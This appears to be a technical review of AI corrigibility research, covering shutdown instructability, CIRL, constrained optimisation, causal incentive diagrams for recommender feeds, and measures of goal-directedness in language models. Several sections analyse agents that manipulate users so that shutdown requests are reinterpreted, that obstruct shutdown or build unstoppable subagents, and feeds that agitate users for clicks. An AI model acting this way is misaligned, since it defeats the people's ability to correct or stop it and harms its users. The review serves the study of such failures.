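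Suppose the right service is worth 1, or 2 if the agent has manipulated the user. The wrong service is worth −1, and shutdown is worth 0. (The printed formula makes the wrong service worth 0 after manipulation, which contradicts the paper's result of −2/3.)

| Policy | Average if the agent is right about the user | Average if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Don't manipulate, obey | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Manipulate, then decode the request | 4/3 | −2/3 |

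If the agent assigns probability $p$ to one kind of user, manipulating that user and decoding the request has an expected value of $\frac{4}{3}p - \frac{2}{3}(1-p) = 2p - \frac{2}{3}$. This exceeds 2/3 when $p$ is greater than 2/3, so a CIRL agent that is 90% sure of the user's type manipulates the user. If it is wrong, it translates every report into something the user didn't want and averages −2/3. The instructable policy avoids this risk because it doesn't need to decode requests.

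A wrong prior is especially harmful here because the agent uses it to interpret the instructions that would otherwise correct it. When one user says "shut down", the agent interprets this as a request for service 2. Carey and Everitt also cite the example as a case of obstruction under a change that preserves vigilance. With these payoffs, the change does not preserve vigilance, because under the other pattern of reports, a user who wants shutdown asks for something else and gets an unwanted service. Their general theorem still implies that the policy is obstructive under some vigilance-preserving change, because the policy ignores requests for shutdown.

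### Constrained optimisation

The new algorithm turns the definition of instructability into a set of constraints:

$$\max_\pi E_\pi[R] \quad\text{subject to}\quad P_\pi(C=0)=1,\;\; P_\pi(S=0 \mid do(H=0))=1,\;\; E_\pi[U_{S=0}] \ge 0.$$

Here $C=0$ means that the human is vigilant. $R$ can be any reward, even a badly chosen one. By Proposition 19, if at least one policy satisfies all three constraints, the algorithm returns a shutdown instructable policy, because those constraints are the definition of shutdown instructability.

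In the example where both indifference methods failed, a manipulation bonus of 0.1 is no longer enough to make the agent manipulate users. Manipulating users and then obeying them would violate the vigilance constraint, so the agent obeys them without manipulating them. The agent and the users each get 1/2 on average. With a bonus of 0.6, however, the agent does better by manipulating all users and then always shutting down. This satisfies the constraints because no user incurs a loss, but the users get 0.

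Carey and Everitt raise the main objection themselves. Vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility $U$, so a designer would have to specify $U$ to apply the algorithm directly. But a designer who could specify $U$ could build an agent to maximise it and would have much less need for instructions. Corrigibility was supposed to protect people from mistakes in the agent's utility function, and an algorithm that starts from the correct function doesn't provide that protection.

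The vigilance constraint requires the agent to know only whether shutdown would be better given each set of information the human might have, which is less than knowing all of $U$. But an agent that knew this could shut down at the right times without being asked. A shutdown request would then matter mainly if the human's wishes changed, and Carey and Everitt accept that instructability could still help with non-obstruction in that case.

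They reply that designers can approximate the constraints without knowing $U$ in full. To support vigilance, AI advisers could debate a plan's merits, the agent could learn to explain the consequences of its plans, and interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, could help detect lies. To support caution, designers could penalise actions with large or irreversible effects. The formal definition then serves as a reasonable target for these methods, but the guarantee in Proposition 19 applies only to constraints that hold exactly. Nobody has shown how much of the guarantee still holds when a debate or a lie detector replaces the vigilance constraint.

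The algorithm also needs an accurate model of how people respond. In the example with three possible wishes, suppose the agent is sure that manipulated users report the next number. It could then manipulate the user, provide service 1 if they report 2, and otherwise shut down, and this policy would seem to satisfy every constraint. The agent expects it to average 2/3, the same as leaving users alone and obeying them, so the algorithm could return either policy. If manipulated users actually report the number after next, those who want shutdown report 2 and get service 1 instead, and the average is −1/3. The agent still obeys every shutdown request, but its users are no longer vigilant.

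### Ranking safety above the task

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* tries to avoid specifying the human's utility by giving the agent five separate scores. In order of priority, they reward

- waiting for human approval;
- keeping the off switch working;
- making only true statements;
- having little impact on what could be achieved afterwards;
- doing the task.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the scores. The weights are far enough apart that it never gives up approval, truth or low impact to do better on the task.

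The paper adds messages from the AI to a one-round version of Garber and colleagues' game and proves that the agent in this version always waits for approval, even if the human makes mistakes. In the off-switch example above, the agent would wait and get 3.8 on average, even though acting would get it 4.

Waiting guarantees obedience in this game only because the paper defines "off" to include every state that follows when a human tells a waiting agent to switch off. The switch therefore always works, and the score for protecting it never varies. Representing an agent that had secretly built an unstoppable subagent would require a different model.

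**Vigilance and caution.** The paper also proves that corrigibility and benefit to the human are independent of each other. Corrigibility alone does not guarantee a benefit, because an agent can wait for approval every time and still do harm if a careless person always approves. To get that guarantee, the paper assumes that the human is vigilant and that shutdown is acceptable on average, and applies Carey and Everitt's result that instructable agents are beneficial.

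The truthfulness score makes vigilance easier but does not ensure it, because an agent that says nothing makes no false statements and so gets a full score. In the file-deletion game, the agent's only reason to tell the human which code it has would be that this improves its task score, which in that game equals the human's payoff. If the task score were wrong, as designers fear it may be, the agent could have a reason to withhold what the human needed to know. The paper's benefit guarantee does not address this problem, because it also measures benefit by the task score.

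**Several rounds.** A further theorem covers longer interactions, subagents and scores learned with some error. It requires every new subagent to inherit the same five scores, so the design rules out incorrigible subagents by stipulation. Its other assumptions are very restrictive. Let $\gamma$ now be the discount factor, the value of a reward one round later relative to the same reward now, and let $\alpha_4$ be the weight on low impact. The theorem requires the safety margin for low impact, which is less than $\alpha_4$, to exceed

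$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,B_{\max},$$

where $B_{\max}$ includes the four safety weights and is therefore greater than $4\alpha_4$. This is possible only if $8\gamma/(1-\gamma) < 1$, so $\gamma$ must be below 1/9. The agent has to care less than a ninth as much about the next round as about the present one.

The theorem's bound on the probability of unsafe behaviour also contains the factor $(\gamma^{-T}-1)/(\gamma^{-1}-1)$ for $T$ rounds. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and ten rounds, this factor is more than a billion, so the bound is informative only if the errors are tiny. The guarantee of benefit is even weaker, because it requires the lowest expected task score in any safe history to be at least as high as the maximum possible score. Even if the two are equal, the formula allows no error.

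The paper acknowledges that when adversaries can modify agents, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary modified agent will ever behave incorrigibly, although checks over a fixed, short period are feasible.

Nayebi's (2026) AAAI workshop paper on machine ethics starts from the same five requirements, which the 2025 paper adapted from Soares and colleagues. The requirements cover the agent and its shutdown button but not the human's vigilance.

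| Method | Obedience | Vigilance | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | for requests that occur, if still possible | assumed | assumed |
| Causal indifference | yes, if possible | assumed | assumed |
| CIRL | no | yes, when aligned | no |
| Constrained optimisation | yes | yes, given $U$ and an accurate model | yes, given $U$ and an accurate model |
| *Core Safety Values* | yes, by the rules of the game | assumed | assumed |

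Carey and Everitt found that no earlier proposal gives full instructability without strong assumptions, and the same is therefore true of the proposal in *Core Safety Values*. It makes deference much less dependent on what the agent believes about the human, which is an advantage over CIRL. But like the indifference methods, it relies on the human to know when to say no.

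## How the choice of diagram changes the answer

Every result so far takes its diagram as given, but two careful people can draw different diagrams of the same system and reach opposite conclusions about its incentives.

### One learner, two diagrams

Carey credits Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, with an example of this. In it, a Q-learner, which learns to estimate how much reward each action will bring, acts in an environment with two time steps. Its action affects the next state, which affects the reward.

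The natural diagram treats the whole learner as the agent. The path $D \to S' \to R$ runs from the learner's action through the next state to the reward, so the diagram admits a control incentive on the next state. This fits the common intuition that such a learner can gain by shaping its environment.

Inside the learner, however, a simpler function looks up the estimates and picks the action with the highest one. The estimate for action $d$ in state $s$ is

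$$q(s,d) = E[R \mid s,d].$$

If this inner function is the agent, its utility is the estimate, which depends only on the present state and the action. The action still changes the next state, but no path leads from the next state to the estimate. The agent therefore no longer has an incentive to control the next state, and its influence on that state counts as a side effect.

Suppose a Q-learner runs the feed and has learned that political posts average 7 clicks and apolitical posts average 5. If users instead had the opinions they would have after seeing apolitical posts, political posts would get only 4 clicks. In a diagram of the whole learner, there is therefore a control incentive on opinion, but in a diagram of the inner function there is none, because its stored estimate would stay at 7. Both diagrams describe the same system, which shows political posts and agitates an extra 60% of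 its users.

The second diagram contains no false arrows. It correctly implies that the estimate would not change if somebody altered users' opinions and left the estimates alone. But 3 of the 7 clicks in that estimate come from opinions the posts have changed. Carey warns that the influence may therefore still be "finely-tuned to the agent's objective", which people would not expect of a side effect.

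A feed with a path-specific objective also has no control incentive on opinion, but it shows apolitical posts. The two diagrams give the same result even though the feeds behave in opposite ways. The feeds differ in how their designers obtained the utility function, which the arrows don't show.

### Finding the agent by experiment

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose to settle such disputes by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly will block the water as well as any plug, but it is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

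To test for adaptation, they give each variable a second variable, its *mechanism*, which specifies how it depends on its inputs. The mechanism of a decision is the policy. An intervention on an ordinary variable comes after the agent has settled on a policy, whereas an intervention on a mechanism comes early enough for the agent to learn about it and adapt. The procedure then has three steps:

1. Hold everything fixed except two variables or mechanisms, vary one of them, and draw an arrow if the other responds. Repeat this for every pair.
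2. Take each arrow from the mechanism of $W$ to the mechanism of $V$. Call it *terminal* if the response survives when $W$ no longer affects anything downstream, but disappears when $V$ no longer does.
3. For each terminal arrow, label $V$ a decision and $W$ a utility. Decisions and utilities that terminal arrows connect belong to the same agent.

The paper's example is a mouse on ice that chooses to go left or right. It slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right finds the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$, and choosing left with probability 0.30. The mouse would choose left if it knew that it would now slip three quarters of the time, or if it knew instead that the cheese was now usually on the left, so its policy responds to both mechanisms. But if finding cheese no longer depended on where the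 mouse ended up, its policy would stop responding to the ice, because its position is only a means to its utility, the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under five assumptions. These require, among other things, that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can set any variable to any function of its inputs.

The method can distinguish the two feeds. If political posts stopped agitating people who would otherwise have stayed calm, those posts would average 4 clicks, against 5 for apolitical posts. A retrained Q-learner would then switch to apolitical posts, while the path-specific feed would keep choosing the same posts. The recommender that chooses between a calm post and a stirring one needs a different experiment, because the stirring post would still score higher, by 0.35 to 0.30, if it stopped shifting opinions.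 If the calm post shifted opinions instead, it would score higher by 0.40 to 0.35, and the recommender would switch to it. A single experiment that finds no adaptation is therefore weak evidence that the system never adapts.

The method also explains what went wrong with the diagram of the inner function. According to Kenton and colleagues, conclusions from the arrows are reliable only if no mechanism except a decision's responds to another mechanism. The Q-learner's estimates break this rule because the learner fits them to past rewards, so they change when users start to react differently.

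Kenton and colleagues direct the same criticism at *Agent Incentives*, although Tom Everitt is an author of both papers. The earlier paper proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, and concluded that this removes the incentive to change opinions. The conclusion holds if the predictions leave out the effect of posts on opinions. If the designers fit the predictor to past clicks, as is common, the predictions include that effect. The published diagram fits both systems. Kenton and colleagues say that this "casts doubt on the reliability of graphical incentive analysis" and on several papers that apply it.

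Treating any chain of responses from the opinion mechanism to the policy as a sign of goal-directed influence may go too far in the other direction. Suppose unshifted users click on the stirring post only 25% of the time. A path-specific recommender with the calm post as its baseline then shows the calm post, which scores 0.30 against 0.25 for the stirring post. If the calm post began to shift everyone's opinion, the baseline opinion would shift too, and the recommender would switch to the stirring post, which would score 0.50 against 0.40 for the calm post. The recommender's choice therefore depends on how posts affect opinions, even though its objective doesn't reward it for affecting them.

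### What the experiments leave to the modeller

The procedure starts from a list of variables that the analyst chooses. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that if the list omits a utility, the procedure will label that utility's inputs as utilities. An analyst who measured the feed's posts and its users' opinions, but not their clicks, would conclude that agitation is itself one of the feed's utilities.

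Somebody also has to decide which variables are mechanisms. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object that this labelling is manual and that the method classifies a system only as an agent or not. Carey thinks the method might make incentive analysis less sensitive to modelling choices, but says researchers need to understand this remaining dependence better.

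The answer also depends on what counts as part of the system. If somebody replaced a heater with a cooler, the existing thermostat would not adapt, but its designers would have built a different one if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. The same applies to trained policies such as the frozen network in the war game. Somebody assessing a deployed model and somebody assessing the company's training process could both apply the definition correctly and disagree about whether the system is an agent.

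Even a correct diagram may not settle which incentives a system has. Kenton and colleagues discuss a version of Christiano's problem with an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which tells the actor how much reward to expect from each. A diagram with the critic as its only agent shows no control incentive on the state or the reward, although the system as a whole is clearly trying to influence both. Their procedure finds two agents, so the single-agent definition no longer applies. Carey points out that drawing the Q-learner's estimator as a second agent would not change which variables meet the graphical criterion. A coarser diagram that merges the actor and critic does show the control incentive, and Kenton and colleagues consider that diagram accurate too.

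The procedure can also merge agents that should stay separate. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the human and the robot share a utility, which violates one of the five assumptions. The procedure then attributes all their decisions to one agent, which is a serious error when studying whether the robot defers to the human.

The experiments are still useful despite these problems. They turn a disagreement about a diagram into a question about what would happen if people reacted differently to posts, which researchers can often answer with a simulation. Kenton and colleagues also suggest using the experiments as thought experiments when nobody can run them.

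AI systems could do some of the drawing, but *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents* (2026) argues against letting them supply the arrows. Agents would explain the data, recommend an algorithm and help interpret the result, but their suggestions would stay separate from the tests that determine the graph, to keep a language model's guesses out of the inference. People would still have to approve the choices that go into the inference.

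### How many decisions to draw

The number of decisions in a diagram also matters. In Carey's combination lock example, the lock opens only if the agent enters a 9 twice. If one decision sets both digits, the optimal choice is 9 and 9. Changing only the second digit to its value under the alternative choice of 9 and 8 would keep the lock shut, so the diagram gives a control incentive on the second digit without qualification.

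With two decisions, the incentive depends on the first entry. Carey's four versions of a multi-decision incentive can then lead to different answers. The strictest requires the incentive to hold under every policy for the other decisions, while the weakest requires it to hold under at least one such policy.

Each version implies the next weaker one, but not the other way round. Suppose the agent can use a key at the first decision instead of entering a digit, and the key opens the lock whatever the agent does next. If both ways of opening the lock are worth 1, both are optimal, but the second digit matters only if the agent enters a 9 first. If using the key is worth 2, the second digit matters only under a policy that isn't optimal.

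| Incentive on the second digit | Every policy | Every optimal policy | At least one optimal policy | At least one policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits only | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Key worth the same | no | no | yes | yes |
| Key worth more | no | no | no | yes |

A claim that a multi-decision system "has no incentive" to do something is therefore ambiguous. The most reassuring reading is that no policy for the other decisions would create the incentive, which the graphical criteria can confirm. This reading also covers systems that have not learned the best policy. An agent that never discovered the key would have a reason to control the second digit, even if an optimal agent would not.

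### What the arrows cannot settle

When a graph admits an incentive, the actual system may not have it. Carey notes that nobody has established how often models with a suitable path have the incentive. He suggests that a proof might resemble the argument that variables connected in a graph are almost always statistically dependent. Such a proof would include incentives of any size, so designers would still need to know how strong the incentive was.

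Measuring an incentive's strength is much harder than checking the diagram for a path. The definitions of response, control and impact incentives all use cross-world quantities, which experiments cannot always identify. Carey concludes that researchers will need either extra independence assumptions or new definitions that are easier to test.

He defends the criteria as best suited to situations where experts know which variables affect which but not by how much. Designers of AI systems are often in this position, because many of the arrows follow from their own choices about the agent and its objective. They could not draw the graph if they knew less, and they might not need it if they had abundant experimental data from which to compute the safety property directly. Knowing the design is not always enough to settle the diagram, however, since the Q-learner's designers would know every line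 of its code and could still draw either one.

In some situations, which variables affect one another depends on what has already happened. A tree of possible events describes these situations better than a fixed graph does. Carey suggests developing graphical criteria for such trees.

Other agents cause a further problem, because they may react to a policy as well as to the actions it produces. Suppose two neighbours each decide whether to help the other. Helping affects only the other neighbour's utility, so the diagram has no path from either neighbour's decision to their own utility. But if the first neighbour is known to help only people who help back, the second has a reason to help, and the first gains from having that policy. A criterion for single agents would miss this. It can also admit an incentive that could not arise if the other neighbour acted rationally.

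At the end of his thesis, Carey asks why only a handful of later works have used incentive concepts in practical experiments. One likely reason is that designers need knowledge that is hard to get. For example, to apply a path-specific objective to a recommender, they need either the system's own causal model of how it manipulates people or data on how preferences develop naturally. Most leading AI systems did not use causal models when he wrote in 2024, and data about users can be expensive. There is also no guarantee that the safer system would perform as well as the original.

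He recommends that researchers start from a safety problem and use incentive concepts where they help, instead of developing the concepts first and then looking for applications. His work on shutdown took this approach and ended up relying on obedience, vigilance and caution, which depend on exactly how one variable responds to another.

### Do results about optimal policies apply to trained models?

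The definitions of incentives refer to optimal policies, and a trained language model is unlikely to follow one. If no path leads from the decision through a variable to the utility, then no policy, optimal or not, gains anything by influencing that variable. But the absence of a response incentive only means that some optimal policy ignores the variable, such as an applicant's gender. A poorly trained predictor might still use it. A trained model may also fail to act on an incentive that is present.

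All of this assumes that the diagram contains the right utility, which is far from obvious for a language model. MacDermott and colleagues offer a way to test a candidate. They call a system goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that one can predict its behaviour by assuming that it pursues that function. For a single decision with $n$ options, their measure is

$$\max_{\pi'}\; E_\pi\!\left[\log \pi'(D \mid pa) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right],$$

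where $\pi$ is the system's actual policy. Each $\pi'$ is a prediction for an agent at one level of skill, and is as random as possible given the expected utility that such an agent achieves. Subtracting $\log\frac{1}{n}$ compares the best of these predictions with a uniform guess.

In their example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 80%, for an average log-probability of $0.8\log 0.8 + 0.2\log 0.2 \approx -0.50$. A uniform guess gives $\log\frac{1}{2} \approx -0.69$. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moved towards the cheese, or always away from it, would score the maximum of 0.69.

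MacDermott and colleagues also tried the measure in a small gridworld with a cliff. Scores fell as they made the agent's moves more random. When they enlarged the goal area, an optimal agent's score for reaching it also fell, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for it.

The measure cannot replace the distinction between a control incentive and a side effect. In the version of the feed where agitation adds no clicks, political posts are still the best way to agitate users, so a feed that always shows them scores 0.69 for goal-directedness towards clicks and the same towards users' opinions. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a spurious goal can predict behaviour well in familiar circumstances, and suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might expose it. They also warn against applying the measure to a language model's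 text output, because every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose an alternative that is simpler to compute. It is based on whether a policy looks nearly optimal for many sparse reward functions, which reward few outcomes. They tested it only in toy environments.

Neither measure separates a model that isn't trying from one that isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address this by comparing a model's performance with what its own capabilities would allow:

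$$\frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of its capabilities} - \text{random performance}}.$$

In one of their tasks, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and could use a noisy measuring tool any number of times. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, so a random pair averages 15 cm. To estimate what each model could achieve, the researchers tested separately how accurately it measured, then simulated the towers it would have built with errors of that size. A model that could average 17 cm but actually averaged 16 cm would score $(16-15)/(17-15) = 0.5$.

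They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most were not fully goal-directed, even though the main tasks involved at most five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the results could not rule out that they were fully goal-directed. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was part of a larger task, and motivational prompts helped only somewhat.

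These results are evidence against assuming that a language model will exploit every incentive in its diagram. But they are a year and a half old, and they leave out the reasoning models of the time, which often invented the environment's responses. The tasks measured how hard models worked towards a goal given by a user, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model would pursue an incentive its designers had created by accident.

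*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with probes of a model's internal activations. The agent it studied was sensitive to task difficulty and to irrelevant goal-like cues, but it handled instrumental goals and difficulty-preserving changes well. The paper cautions against relying on behaviour alone because consistent failure may reflect a lack of capability instead of a lack of goal-directedness. A model that ignores a control incentive may lack the capability to act on it, and a more capable successor with the same diagram could behave very differently.
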